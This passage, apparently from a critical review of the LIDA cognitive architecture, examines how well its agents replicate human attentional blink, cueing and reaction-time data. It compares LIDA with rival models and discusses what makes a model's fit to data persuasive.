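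The other conflict concerns the distractor after the first target. Madl and Franklin state that the blink does not depend on this distractor, but in their account of lag 2 it gives the rival coalition its head start. Removing it should therefore weaken the blink without abolishing it, as happens in people. The mechanism they describe thus fits the data better than their summary of it does.

Madl and Franklin compare LIDA with four other models in a table that marks which effects each can account for. In a longer version of the table in the thesis, LIDA accounts for the most effects. A mark means that the model offers a conceptual explanation, so a simulated effect counts the same as one explained in a sentence or two. Madl and Franklin do say that their model would need further simulations to verify these explanations.

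### Whether the blink needs a workspace

The dip in attention was new to LIDA, but it closely resembles a mechanism that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proposed in 2005 to explain the blink. Their model is a neural network with layers for input, detection and decision, plus a second network that represents the locus coeruleus and adjusts how strongly the first one responds. After a burst of activity for the first target, the locus coeruleus can't strengthen the response to the second. Unlike LIDA, the model has no global workspace or broadcast.

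A figure in Madl's thesis plots human accuracy at each lag over the activity of the monkey's neuron, and accuracy is lowest where activity is lowest. The curve that Madl and Franklin put into the agent therefore already had roughly the shape they wanted the agent to produce. If the chance of reporting the second target simply followed the modulation, accuracy would be high at 107 ms, low at 213 ms and high again at 427 ms, whether or not anything competed for consciousness.

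Madl and Franklin acknowledge that their model, like most of its rivals, relies on a depleted attentional resource, but reply that in LIDA the second target also competes in the Global Workspace with the distractor that follows it. They also claim that the second target goes unreported because it fails to join the brain-wide theta-gamma network that they think underlies conscious contents. The agent does not simulate brain waves, so its result can't support that claim.

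The point about competition is partly convincing. When only one target appears, the agent broadcasts it because nothing competes with it. A weak second target with nothing competing against it should also be broadcast, so in LIDA the dip alone would not cause a blink. Competition alone would not cause one either, because the target codelet's higher base level would let the targets win at every lag. Madl and Franklin could have checked this by running the agent once with the modulation held constant and once without the distractor codelet. If accuracy at lag 2 recovered both times, that would show that the program needs both parts to produce a blink, but not that people do.

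A better simulation would use streams for which the two explanations predict different results, and human data already exist for two such cases. Di Lollo and colleagues showed people three targets in a row. The third arrived about 200 ms after the first, at the same point as the second target in an ordinary lag-2 trial. People reported the third target as often as the first, although they should have missed it if the dip alone decides the outcome.

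LIDA's competition can explain this because no distractor appeared while the modulation was high. The third target's coalition is weak, but it only has to beat a distractor that also arrives during the dip and comes from a weaker codelet. Madl and Franklin instead suggest that successive targets all join one coalition, but four targets at 107 ms each take longer to arrive than the roughly 200 ms before a broadcast.

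In the other case, Chun and Potter replaced one distractor with a blank screen. The blink shrank when the blank came immediately after the first target, but not when it came one position later. If the blink depended only on the time since the first target, it should be the same in both conditions. In LIDA, the blink should shrink only when the blank comes immediately after the first target, because only that blank removes the rival coalition's head start.

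If the agent reproduced both results with its settings unchanged, Madl and Franklin would have good evidence that the competition contributes to the dip. The same success would be weaker evidence for a global workspace, since other models explain these results through the distractor's effect on attention or control.

A workspace alone also has trouble reproducing the blink data. In 2003, Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux built a detailed neural simulation of the blink in which the first target, once it reaches the workspace, inhibits later visual input. According to Taatgen and colleagues, this model spares the second target when both appear simultaneously but fails to produce lag-1 sparing. LIDA avoids this failure by letting a single coalition carry two targets, so the claim that only one content is conscious at a time depends heavily on what counts as one content.

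### Rival models of the blink

Several models explain the blink without a broadcast, and some of them reproduce far more data than the LIDA agent does.

Bowman and Wyble's simultaneous type, serial token model addresses how the brain keeps events separate. The brain can identify several items at once, but to remember an item it must also record that the item occurred and when it came relative to others. They call the identity a type and the record of its occurrence a token. Detecting a target triggers a boost of attention lasting about 100 ms, which helps bind the target to a token. The system then withholds further boosts until the binding is complete, so that later items do not get mixed in. A second target that arrives during this period fades before it can get its own token.

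At lag 1, the second target benefits from the first one's boost, and both become attached to the same token, so people remember both but may lose their order. LIDA's explanation is similar, but the targets share a coalition instead of a token. Bowman and Wyble implemented the model as a neural network, simulated a range of findings and tested its new predictions in their own experiments.

Madl and Franklin took their human data from a test of a closely related theory, which Wyble and Bowman had developed with colleagues, including Potter. In that theory, a first target draws a brief burst of attention to its location. Potter and colleagues used the theory to predict lag-1 sparing for pictures that people had never seen before, and then found the effect. Madl and Franklin built their agent after this result was known. In a second experiment, Potter and colleagues used two streams side by side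 to test whether sparing depends on the targets appearing in the same place, and they report that both experiments supported their theory. LIDA's target codelet, as described, collects targets regardless of location, so nothing in it would limit sparing to one location.

Olivers and Meeter's 2008 boost and bounce theory explains the blink without appealing to limited capacity. Detecting the first target strengthens the processing of the next item. If that item is a distractor, the system responds with strong, temporary suppression, which causes the second target to be missed. When several targets appear in a row, no distractor gets the boost, so no suppression follows. Like this theory, LIDA's head start ties the blink to the distractor after the first target.

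Models also make different predictions about how the difficulty of identifying the first target affects the blink. If the blink lasts until the brain has finished with the first target, a harder target should cause a larger blink. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reports no such effect, and names boost and bounce and the locus coeruleus theory as the only two accounts that do not require it. This result supports the dip that LIDA's developers borrowed, though not the workspace they added to it. However, the evidence is mixed, because the blink grew when Taatgen and colleagues rotated the first target, which presumably made it harder to recognise.

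Taatgen and colleagues attribute the blink to too much control. Their model uses ACT-R, the rule-based architecture whose timing Madl and colleagues had compared with LIDA's. Storing a target in memory takes about 250 ms. The model can detect other targets during that time, but it includes an unnecessary rule that suspends detection to protect the target being stored when the model recognises a distractor. At lag 1, the next item is a target, so a higher-priority rule for handling targets takes over and detection continues.

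Taatgen and colleagues compared their model with human accuracy at nine lags, while Madl and Franklin used three. The model also reproduced the results for three targets in a row, for blanks in the stream and for items shown twice as fast. Eight of the 37 people in the main dataset showed no blink, and Taatgen and colleagues matched their results just by removing the model's protective rule. To explain these results with LIDA, a modeler would have to assume that these people have no dip, or that distractors never win in them.

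The model also predicted, surprisingly, that a second task would reduce the blink, because keeping the system busy should crowd out the low-priority rule. Thirty people did the usual task both alone and while watching for a moving grey dot to turn red. The blink was smaller with the dot, though apparently only for people who had done the ordinary task first. A second experiment that controlled for practice confirmed the reduction. People report the first target less often at lag 1, but the basic model doesn't reproduce this. Taatgen and colleagues needed a different visual module to account for that and for people confusing the order of the targets.

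*A TVA-based model of the Attentional Blink* (Petersen, 2024) extends the theory of visual attention (TVA), a mathematical theory that Claus Bundesen published in 1990. Petersen had found that people process the second target more slowly during the blink, which suggests a bottleneck when the brain encodes it. The model's equations can be fitted to one person's data at a time, and they predict lag-1 sparing, swapped targets and effects of the first target's difficulty. Madl and Franklin compared their agent only with averages across people, which may hide large differences between individuals.

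LIDA's main advantage over specialised models should be its generality, since one architecture is supposed to perform many tasks. In *A Skill-based Approach to Modeling the Attentional Blink*, Hoekstra, Martens and Taatgen (2019) pursued the same goal more directly. They first built models of a visual search task and two memory tasks, then assembled a blink model from the skills those models already contained: searching, storing, retrieving and responding. Their architecture, PRIMs, has a "central workspace", but this is a set of buffers through which its modules exchange information and involves no claim about consciousness.

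In their model, the blink comes from storing each target separately. Storage takes about 200 ms, during which the model can do nothing else. The model reproduces the drop at lags 2 and 3 in Chun and Potter's data and the slow recovery from lag 4 onwards. LIDA's modulation returns to its starting level by 427 ms, so with the same curve LIDA would probably recover too early in Chun and Potter's experiment.

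Hoekstra and colleagues then replaced the storage skill with one that waits for both targets and stores them together, and the blink disappeared. Ferlazzo and colleagues had found the same in people. Participants looking for a vowel and a consonant showed no blink when told to report the two as a single syllable. The letters are the same under both instructions, so a dip that automatically follows the first target cannot explain the difference. LIDA could use a codelet that looks for a whole syllable and puts both letters into one coalition. But when the letters are 200 or 300 ms apart, that codelet would have to keep the first out of the broadcast until the second arrived, and nothing in the published model does that.

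## The attention agent and later comparisons with human data

In the attentional blink agent, Madl set by hand how strongly each codelet could push its content towards the Global Workspace. Faghihi, McCall and Franklin wanted their 2012 agent to learn these strengths from its own broadcasts. They tested it on an adapted version of an experiment published in 2010 by Van Bockstaele, Verschuere, De Houwer and Crombez, in which a flash of colour draws people's attention to one side of a screen.

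### The task and the result

The screen is black, with a cross in the middle and a white rectangle on either side. Each trial has four steps:

| Step | Duration | What is on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 1,000 ms | Both rectangles are white |
| Cue | 200 ms | One rectangle turns green or pink |
| Gap | 20 ms | Both rectangles are white again |
| Target | Until the response | A small black rectangle appears inside one of the white ones |

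The person or agent presses a key to indicate whether the target is on the left or the right. In a congruent trial the target appears on the same side as the cue, and in an incongruent trial it appears on the opposite side. The program chooses both sides at random, so the cue does not help predict where the target will be, nor does its colour affect which key is correct.

The agent averaged 360 ms in congruent trials and 380 ms in incongruent ones. In the 2014 overview, Franklin and colleagues give these averages once, apparently for both people and the agent. In the tutorial, Franklin and colleagues give them for the agent and call human performance similar. The 20 ms advantage for congruent trials is the same in both accounts, but it is less clear that the human averages were also exactly 360 and 380 ms.

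Neither account gives the number of trials, the error rates or the spread of individual times. The spread matters when the difference is this small. If the agent ran on the reaction time agent's settings, the waits between its scheduled steps would give individual times a standard deviation of about 33 ms. Distinguishing a 20 ms difference from chance would then take more than 20 trials in each condition.

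The overall speed is plausible for a person, since both averages fall within the 356–400 ms that people need to choose between two responses. But if this agent, like the reaction time agent, leaves out the 20 ms a nerve signal takes to reach the hand, there would be a mismatch as large as the cueing effect even if its averages equaled those of people.

It is also unclear why this agent is so much slower than the reaction time agent, which took 283 ms. Both agents have two possible actions, only one of which is correct at a time. The newer agent takes 77 ms longer even in congruent trials, because of either a longer interval or an extra step, but neither account identifies which.

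### How LIDA is supposed to learn what to attend to

The higher an attention codelet's base-level activation, the less striking content has to be for the codelet to get it broadcast. LIDA therefore learns what to attend to by changing base levels and adding new codelets. In theory, it can do both after every broadcast.

Changing a base level is the simpler of the two. A codelet's base level rises with each win and otherwise slowly decays, and the model eventually discards codelets that rarely win. LIDA's builders call this selectionist learning.

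New codelets come from a built-in default codelet, which puts forward whatever is most active in the Workspace. Its maximum activation is low, so it usually wins only when no specialised codelet has a strong candidate. When it wins, LIDA creates a new codelet that looks for the most active part of the winning coalition. The new codelet's starting base level depends on the default codelet's base level and the coalition's activation. The builders call this instructionalist learning.

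Suppose an agent sees a green rectangle for the first time. The default codelet puts it forward, it wins, and LIDA creates a codelet for green rectangles. The next time one appears, the new codelet can form a coalition for it, and each win makes the next one easier. LIDA creates these codelets freely and relies on decay to remove those that aren't useful.

The base level is meant to track how useful a codelet has been, but the rule raises it whenever the codelet wins, whether or not the broadcast helped the agent. In the cueing task, the cue is the only event on the screen for 200 ms, so a codelet for the cue should win on nearly every trial and grow stronger. The agent would then learn to attend to the cue, even though it carries no information about the target.

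When LIDA selects an action, it creates an expectation codelet that checks for the result. According to Franklin and colleagues, the codelet's base level rises if the expected result occurs and falls if it does not. This is closer to learning from usefulness, but it applies only to the results of the agent's own actions.

### Which parts of the learning ran

Franklin and colleagues report that both kinds of learning occurred with each broadcast in the cueing experiment. If the default codelet had won, the agent acquired a new codelet for the content it had just broadcast, and if a specialised codelet had won, that codelet's base level rose. The default codelet's base level was already at its maximum, so winning could not raise it.

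An earlier passage in the same tutorial conflicts with this. It says that new attention codelets form from old ones "in theory", but that the group had not yet developed this process. The 2014 overview also lists the learning of new attention codelets as a planned feature, although the attention agent was two years old by then.

Faghihi, McCall and Franklin may have written learning code for this one agent that never became part of the general framework. The tutorial's table of implemented parts is consistent with this. It lists some mechanisms as existing only in individual agents, and it marks learning as partly implemented, with the 2012 agent as one example. This would explain the statement in the overview, which is mostly about the framework, but not fully explain the contradiction within the tutorial. The claim that existing codelets are strengthened is safer, because nothing in the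 tutorial contradicts it.

The tutorial's account of the experiment does not mention expectation codelets. Intention codelets look for content that could help an agent reach a goal it has deliberately chosen. The experiment's agent can't have used them, because LIDA's deliberate decision making had not been implemented.

### Where the 20 ms comes from

Franklin and colleagues' published explanation of the cueing effect relies on Procedural Memory and does not mention learning. Procedural Memory holds one scheme for pressing the left key and another for pressing the right. When the agent broadcasts a cue on the left, Procedural Memory copies the "left" scheme to Action Selection. If the target then appears on the left, the agent only has to select and execute that copy. If the target appears on the right, Procedural Memory must first copy the other scheme, which adds 20 ms.

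This fits LIDA's general rules fairly well. Procedural Memory can copy a scheme when a broadcast matches much of its context, but Action Selection can choose the action only when its conditions hold. A cue could therefore prepare the "left" response without making the agent press the key too early. Copies from earlier cycles also remain available until they decay.

According to the overview, the scheme is ready by the time the target appears, 220 ms after the cue. That timing needs adjusting, because the group itself estimates that the cue's broadcast starts 200–280 ms after the cue appears, which will often be after the target has appeared. The explanation still works, because the scheme only has to be ready by the time the agent broadcasts the target, around 420–500 ms after the cue. The agent cannot act on the target before that broadcast.

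The size of the effect is harder to credit to the theory. A computer copies a scheme in far less than 20 ms, so the delay must come from the simulated durations that the framework assigns to its tasks. The five main settings of the reaction time agent do not include a separate 20 ms for copying a scheme, and the overview reports no brain measurement to support one. The match would be much more impressive if the builders fixed this duration beforehand for some other reason than if they chose it after seeing the human result, because in that case the agent would only be reproducing the number they gave it.

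Learning is another possible explanation for the difference. Over a whole session, it should help both conditions equally, because cues and targets appear on each side equally often. Learning within a single trial could in principle contribute. If a codelet looked for any change on the left, a cue there would strengthen it just before a target appeared in the same place. Running the agent with learning switched off would test this. If the published explanation is right, the 20 ms difference should remain.

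### Attention or a prepared response

Franklin and colleagues report in the tutorial that the experimenters who tested people explained the faster responses to a target in the same place as the cue by saying that cues attract attention. The agent, however, responds faster because it has prepared a key press. An agent can reproduce a difference in human response times for a different reason, and this task cannot separate the two explanations because a cue on the left both draws attention to the left and suggests the left key.

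A small change to the task would separate the effect of attention from any advantage the cue gives to one key. People could press one key if the target is a square and another if it is a circle, wherever it appears. Attention to the cued side should still help, but the cue would no longer favour either key. Under its existing explanation, the agent should show no difference between congruent and incongruent trials. If people still showed a difference, the explanation in LIDA would have to come from its attention codelets, which the simulation is supposed to be about.

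Trials without a cue would also help, because the difference between 360 and 380 ms could mean that a cue on the correct side speeds people up, a cue on the wrong side slows them down, or both. The agent's explanation implies that a correct cue speeds up the response and a wrong one has no effect. In an incongruent trial, the agent has to copy the correct scheme from scratch, as it would without a cue, so it should take about 380 ms in both cases. If people were faster than that without a cue, the wrong cue must be slowing them down, perhaps because they have to move their attention back.

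As the gap between cue and target gets longer, the prepared scheme decays and the agent's advantage should shrink to nothing. In people, the advantage of an uninformative cue often reverses when the target comes more than about 300 ms after the cue, and they respond more slowly on the cued side, an effect called inhibition of return. Nothing in the published explanation would make the agent slower on the cued side, so a longer gap would be a much harder test than the single gap the builders used.

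Masking the cue so that people could not see it would test the part of the explanation that depends on global workspace theory. Procedural Memory receives the cue only through a conscious broadcast, so an unseen cue should not prepare a response. If the advantage remained, that would be evidence against the agent's explanation. Within LIDA, the advantage could still come from activity that the unseen cue leaves in Perceptual Associative Memory, but that would be a different explanation.

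It is also unclear whether the cue in the cueing task would cause the dip in attention modeled by the attentional blink agent. In that agent, attention dips about 200 ms after a target, and in the cueing task the target appears 220 ms after the cue. If the cue causes the same dip, the target arrives when attention is near its lowest. It would probably still be broadcast, since no distractor competes with it, but its coalition would be weaker and might take longer to reach the threshold. If the cue does not cause a dip, a single program that runs both tasks would have to include a rule for which attended events do.

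### Spatial memory

From 2013, Madl worked mainly on how LIDA could represent places. The Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG)'s publication list, *Papers*, includes five papers on the subject by Madl, Franklin and others from 2013 to 2018. They cover working memory for space, place cells in the hippocampus (neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location), the structure of spatial representations, and spatial memory for robots.

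The tutorial's table lists spatial memory as partly implemented in individual agents and absent from the general software framework. None of the human experiments in the tutorial's chapter on LIDA agents is spatial, so the chapter doesn't compare the spatial models with human data. A good match with how people remember locations would support LIDA's account of spatial memory, but it would not help establish how long a cognitive cycle lasts or whether contents compete for a broadcast.

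### The record after 2014

No further LIDA replication of a human attention or timing experiment appears in the group's record up to 2023. The 2016 tutorial describes the same four agents as the 2014 overview. For attention codelets, its table cites only the attention agent and the attentional blink agent, both from 2012. No later title in the CCRG list mentions another replication. A paper might include a small comparison with human data without mentioning it in the title, but the group had reason to advertise a new replication because it had stressed the importance of running many.

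The group moved on to other parts of the architecture. Daqi Dong and Franklin worked on how LIDA carries out movements after selecting an action. A 2015 paper they wrote with Pulin Agrawal is about estimating human movements from a memory of past errors. Of the later titles, it comes closest to a comparison with human behaviour, but it concerns the control of movement. In 2018 Nisrine Ait Khayi and Franklin published a paper on learning what vervet monkeys' alarm calls mean, as a first step towards language.

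Later papers deal with motivation, the sense of one's own body, and the self. In *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition*, a doctoral dissertation that Franklin supervised, Kugele (2023) starts from the idea that bodies play a fundamental part in thinking.

The group also started building Medical Agent X, a program meant to work through the possible causes of a patient's condition. Franklin and colleagues call this the engineering fork of their method; the science fork is replicating experiments. They planned to judge the program by how well it diagnoses compared with people. Success would show that LIDA is useful, but not that it thinks as a doctor does, because a program can reach the right diagnosis in other ways.

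LIDA's Conscious Contents Queue, which the tutorial's table lists as fully implemented, could have supported another timing experiment. It stores roughly the last three seconds of broadcasts, so an agent can estimate how long an event lasted by counting the broadcasts that contained it. With a broadcast every 100 ms, each estimate would be a whole number of steps, so a 250 ms event would sometimes count as two and sometimes as three. Averages over many trials would still rise smoothly, as human estimates did in Efron's experiments. A comparison with human data would therefore require checking people's individual judgements for steps.

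When the tutorial appeared, the group was also building an agent to replicate a priming experiment that Schmidt had published in 2002, and had found that this required extending the modules that plan and carry out movements. In LIDA, those modules receive some sensory information directly, without waiting for a broadcast, so a prime could alter a movement before the agent became functionally conscious of it. The simulation would have tested the model on fast responses, where the reaction time agent was weakest. The later publication lists contain no paper whose title identifies this agent.

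## How strong a test the four replications are

Across all four experiments, LIDA's builders compared their agents with only ten human figures:

| Agent | Task | Human figures | Settings chosen or parts added | Human result known beforehand | Published measure of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Press a button when a light turns green | 1 average time | Five main timing settings | Yes | A difference of about 40% |
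| Allport | Report whether a jumping line seems to move | 4 average thresholds | Interval for reading the display, 12 line detectors, two hand-written schemes | Yes | None |
| Attentional blink | Report two targets in a stream of pictures | 3 accuracies | Image recognition, a rise and dip in attention, noise, base levels for two codelets | Yes | None |
| Attention | Press a key for the side where a target appears | 2 average times | Learning by attention codelets, 20 ms to copy a scheme | Yes | The 20 ms difference between conditions |

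The model has about as many settings as there are human figures to match. The builders did not tune every setting to a figure, and they took several from brain research. Still, a model that is wrong in its details could easily match ten figures across four tasks.

### What makes a fit persuasive

*How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) argues that psychologists have been too easily impressed by models that match data. Readers also need to know what results the theory could not have matched, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether those results were ever likely. For example, a theory that human reaction times lie between 100 and 1,000 ms will fit almost any experiment, so we learn little when it does. Roberts and Pashler found no theory in psychology that was supported mainly by good fits and later led to clear progress. *Strong theory testing using the prior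 predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) draws the same lesson from their article, that a good fit is persuasive only if the theory could plausibly have failed.

A close match can even favour the wrong model. In *Nice Graphs, Good R2, but Still a Poor Fit?* (2010), Taatgen and van Rijn had 16 students alternately reproduce a short interval (2 seconds) and a long one (3.1 seconds). During the experiment, the researchers shifted the correct length of the long interval up to 3.6 seconds and down to 2.6, but kept the short one the same. The students' reproductions of the short interval drifted along with those of the long one.

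Taatgen and van Rijn then compared two versions of one memory model that differed only in their parameter values. Version A tracked the students' average estimates more closely by the usual measures. Its typical errors were 178 ms for the long interval and 35 ms for the short one, against 229 and 46 ms for version B. But when they analysed what influenced each estimate, they found that version A was badly wrong. After hearing that a short interval was too short, students lengthened the next one by 110 ms, while version A lengthened it by 487 ms and version B by 170 ms.

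Version B, too, succeeds partly because Taatgen and van Rijn tuned it to match those influences. Two further conditions of the experiment would have been a better test, but the model had not yet been run on them, according to a note in the proceedings of the International Conference on Cognitive Modeling (2010).

### What the agents could have got wrong

The reaction time agent is the easiest to judge, because its schedule almost completely determines its speed. If the broadcast comes 200–280 ms after the light changes, and the agent then waits on average for half of a 60–110 ms selection interval, its average reaction time must be between 230 and 335 ms. The experiment's only human figure, an average of 200 ms, is below this range, which counts against the model unless anticipation explains the gap.

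Madl and colleagues nevertheless call the times comparable, though they did not say in advance how large a difference would be too large. Human averages also vary so much between experiments that whether the times count as comparable depends on which people the agent is compared with.

With 12 people, the 95% confidence intervals for Allport's four averages are narrow enough to test the second agent:

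| Display and direction | Human average, 95% interval (ms) | Agent (ms) | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half screen, line speeds up | 85–106 | 96 | Yes |
| Half screen, line slows down | 72–91 | 96 | No |
| Full screen, line speeds up | 78–94 | 84 | Yes |
| Full screen, line slows down | 66–76 | 84 | No |

The agent matched two of the four human results, which is a mixed outcome. It had little chance of matching all four, because it gives the same threshold in both directions, while the human intervals for the two directions do not overlap on the full screen.

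The human data in the attentional blink experiment show a clear drop in accuracy, from 72% at lag 1 to 52% at lag 2, with nearly 600 trials at each lag. A model that produced no drop would have failed. But the agent received an attention curve that already dipped in the right place, so it would probably have produced a drop whether or not the global workspace contributed anything.

A better check, following Taatgen and van Rijn, would look at individual trials. At lag 2, people reported the second target 72% of the time when they had missed the first, and 52% when they had reported it. The agent fails to recognise about one vehicle in seven. When it does not recognise the first target, nothing should set off the rise and dip, so it should usually report the second target. Sorting the agent's trials by whether it reported the first target would show, without any new human data, whether its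 gap is similar to the human gap of 20 percentage points.

If the attention agent's builders had already seen the human result when they chose 20 ms as the time for copying a scheme, the agent may have had no way to fail the test.

None of the four agents predicted a result that psychologists had not already published. Explaining old data can still support a model if its settings come from elsewhere, but new predictions are more convincing. In *Modelling the Attentional Blink*, Bowman and Wyble used their rival model to predict that lag-1 sparing depends on the time between the two targets, not on whether they are adjacent in the stream. They also predicted that a more distinctive second target would make people worse at reporting the first and more likely to report the two in the wrong order. They then ran experiments to test these predictions.

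LIDA seems to make a version of the first prediction. If each picture lasts 54 ms instead of 107, a target at lag 2 arrives while attention is still high, and the agent should usually report it. The distractor between the targets also gets a boost, but the target codelet has the higher base level. LIDA's builders could have tested this with their existing agent.

### One parameter set for every agent

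The strongest claim for the replications is that a single set of parameters produced them. Madl makes this claim for the first three agents, and argues that reproducing different behaviours with "the same mechanism and the same parameter set" makes it more plausible that people have that mechanism. This is a good argument, and it addresses the worry about flexibility, because a builder who has fixed the settings for one task cannot adjust them for the next.

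The question is how much was really fixed. Madl and colleagues list five main timing settings for the reaction time agent. One of them, the interval at which the agent reads its environment, needs a new value for each agent by their own account. That leaves four:

| Setting | Value (ms) | Likely influence on the later results |
|---|---|---|
| Feature detectors | 30 | Could make the Allport agent miss lines, unless other parts compensate |
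| Attention codelets | 200 | Affects how often either agent forms coalitions |
| No-broadcast trigger | 200 | Matters only when no coalition is strong enough to trigger a broadcast |
| Procedural Memory | 110 | Affects when the agent presses a button, but not which content wins |

These settings probably did little to produce the later results. The Allport agent's threshold seems to depend on how long a line remains available after it disappears, which none of the four settings controls. In the blink agent, the timing of the dip comes from recordings of a monkey's neuron. Keeping a number fixed is evidence for a model only if changing it would have spoiled the result. Madl could have checked this by running the blink agent with the attention codelets at 100 and 300 ms instead of 200. If the blink stayed at lag 2, the shared setting would not explain its timing.

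The mechanism also changed. For the third agent, Madl added a vision system and a new attention mechanism, describing them as extensions that let LIDA model tasks it could not model before. In Madl and Franklin's version, a coalition's strength also depends on the modulation and on random noise. The green-light agent had only one coalition at a time, so it did not need the modulation or the noise.

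Taatgen and van Rijn warn about this kind of freedom. A modeller can add a rule to get another 50 ms, or a step of perception to get 200 ms. These additions do not appear in any list of parameters, so a model can seem to have no free parameters while its builder has a lot of freedom. LIDA's modulation had a basis in neuroscience, so it was not an arbitrary patch, but it was a new part added for a task that the old parts could not explain.

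The claim holds in full only if the extended model also reproduces the earlier results. The first two agents' results in the thesis come from the 2011 paper, which did not include the new attention mechanism. Rerunning those agents with the modulation and noise switched on would be an easy and useful test. A green light is a target, so it should cause a rise in attention, and a second green light about 200 ms later should arrive during the dip. Noise might also delay some broadcasts by keeping a coalition below the threshold.

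Even the fixed settings were provisional. Madl and colleagues were developing a new mechanism that would select an action when its activation passed a threshold, instead of checking every 110 ms. If nothing else changed, this would bring the reaction time agent down to roughly 228 ms, which is closer to the human average. But it would be a different model, without one of the original settings.

The attention agent falls outside Madl's claim, and published descriptions do not establish that it used the same timing.

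### Whether the results fall out of the architecture

Madl and colleagues write in their abstract that their results "fall naturally out of" a biologically and computationally plausible architecture. In the methods section, they write that the default timing parameters "have been adjusted to fit the empirical evidence". These statements can both be true, because that evidence comes from the experiments behind the timing estimate, most of which used brain recordings, and a result can follow from parameters that were adjusted to fit other data.

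But "naturally" gives the architecture too much credit. LIDA's design determines the order of events (perception, then a broadcast, then an action) but not how long each takes. A LIDA agent whose attention codelets ran every 50 ms or every 500 ms would follow the design just as closely, but would react much faster or slower than a person. The 283 ms result comes from both the design and five numbers that the builders supplied.

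### Evidence that served twice

Some of the human data, including data on the attentional blink, helped to support the timing estimate before the builders simulated the same effects. Madl and colleagues cite an experiment by Shapiro and colleagues in which people did worst when the second target came about 225 ms after the first. They take this as support for a broadcast at 200–280 ms and for the idea that one cycle can hold only one conscious content. Madl then simulated the blink, with a low point at 213 ms in the agent's task, and offered the result as further support for LIDA.

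The overlap did not change any settings, because the estimated range for the broadcast is the same without the blink. Madl also used different human data for the simulation. But a blink at around 200 ms was part of the evidence for the timing, so a simulated blink cannot independently confirm it.

Reaction times also appear both in the data used to set the model's timing and in the data used to test it. Three of the five experiments behind the estimate for action selection (Bauer's, Nachev's, and VanRullen and Thorpe's) used reaction times. The agent uses the upper limit of that estimate, so Bauer's data, which gave the lower limit, did not directly set its speed. The problem is greater for the cycle as a whole. Madl and colleagues point out that their total of 260–390 ms is on the order of most human reaction times, but they derived part of that total from reaction times.

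The reaction time agent is the most serious case of double use. Its main purpose was to adjust LIDA's intervals until a cycle ran at roughly human speed, so it cannot also be an independent test of whether LIDA runs at human speed. It is fairer to count it as calibration, which leaves three replications and nine human figures.

### A cycle time from the properties of neurons

Many cognitive architectures assume that a central control system selects one action about every 50 ms. In *Spiking neurons and central executive control*, Stewart and Eliasmith (2009) built this system from simulated spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses. They took the neurons' time constants from neuroscience and did not set the cycle time by hand. The model produced a cycle of 46.6 ms.

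The 46.6 ms covers only the choice of an action, so it can't be compared with LIDA's full 260–390 ms. The closest LIDA figure is the 60–110 ms for action selection, and 46.6 ms is a little below that range. LIDA's builders put in the duration of each step, so they cannot also count it as a result. Stewart and Eliasmith derived the duration of a whole process from the properties of single cells, and it could have come out at 10 ms or 200 ms.

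They knew the target was 50 ms, and they had to assume that the cells use the neurotransmitter GABA and one type of receptor for it. But they had an independent reason to choose GABA, because it is the main neurotransmitter in the basal ganglia, where researchers generally think this selection takes place.

### How many models fit a cueing experiment

It is also unclear how many other programs would have matched the human data that the attention agent matched. In *Generating models of attentional cueing and inhibition of return with genetic programming* (2025), Bartlett, Javed and colleagues used an automated search to find programs that match human results in three experiments similar to the one the attention agent performed. The search starts with 3,000 random programs made from simple operations, such as moving attention to the left, storing an item in memory or preparing a response. It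 keeps the programs that best match human accuracy and reaction times, recombines and alters them, and repeats this for 500 generations.

After Bartlett and colleagues removed duplicates, only one best-fitting model remained from each search, so their study does not show that many programs can explain one cueing experiment. They suspect that the small set of operations and their fixed durations, which they took from earlier research, left few ways to match the data.

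Across experiments, though, the winning strategies were quite different:

| Experiment | Average reaction times to match | Typical error (ms) | R² | Strategy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow in the centre, sound in one ear | 6 | 11.7 | 0.70 | Prepare a response from the arrow, keep checking the right side, and answer "left" if nothing appears |
| Brief flash at one side, button press | 8 | 8.5 | 0.90 | Ignore the cue, and keep looking for a stimulus to respond to |
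| Flash at one side, eye movement | 12 | 12.8 | 0.82 | Check the left for a cue, prepare a response, then look for a stimulus |

(R² measures how closely the model's results rise and fall with the human ones, and 1 is a perfect match.)

The second model is the hardest to reconcile with an explanation of cueing through attention. It makes no use of the cue, yet like people it responds faster on the cued side after a 50 ms gap and slower after gaps of 550 and 950 ms. Bartlett and colleagues think their timings may be responsible, since the cue lasted only 50 ms and most operations take longer. They do not claim that people ignore the cue, but the result shows that a program can reproduce a cueing effect and its reversal without the process the experiment is supposed to measure.

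It would therefore be rash to treat the attention agent's single 20 ms difference as evidence for LIDA's account of attention. Bartlett and colleagues had to match 26 average reaction times and still obtained strategies that surprised them. They also tuned their searches by trying different weights for accuracy and speed until they got good models, and by starting two of the searches with a model that already fitted the conditions of most interest. Their goal of finding one model that explains all three experiments is still unmet, as is the goal of finding one parameter set for all LIDA agents.

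### The builders' defence

Madl and colleagues claim less for the fits than their abstract suggests. They call the timing parameters a "first step" towards a well-tuned set. They say more complex agents will need such a set, but that it does not prove the cognitive cycle hypothesis or the timings.

They also value a general architecture over separate models of each task. Some of the many models of simple reaction times fit the data better than LIDA does, but they do not cover missed targets or jumping lines. An architecture that must handle all of these has more ways to fail. By 2014 they acknowledged that LIDA's few simulations could not be compared with about 30 years of work on ACT-R.

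This is a reasonable defence of the research programme but a weaker one of the results so far, because the benefit of generality comes from making one program do every task. LIDA's four results come from four separately configured agents, with new parts added where the task required them. If researchers can add a new mechanism for each experiment, a general architecture is not much more constrained than a collection of specialised models.

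### A test that LIDA could fail

Madl and colleagues cite figures that could be used for a simple test. Young adults take 190–220 ms to respond to a single expected signal and 356–400 ms when they have to choose between two responses, so choosing adds between 136 and 210 ms.

The builders could add a blue light and a second button to the green-light agent without changing any timing settings. The agent would press one button for green and the other for blue. It should still respond in about 283 ms, because the signal passes through the same scheduled steps and only one action applies at a time. With 30 trials of each version, a difference of more than about 17 ms would rarely arise by chance.

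The human figures come from separate studies, so a better test would have the same people do both tasks, with unpredictable delays to limit anticipation. If choosing adds more than 50 ms to their response time, the agent fails the test. Madl and colleagues expect action selection to take longer when more actions are available, but the agent's interval is 110 ms however many there are.

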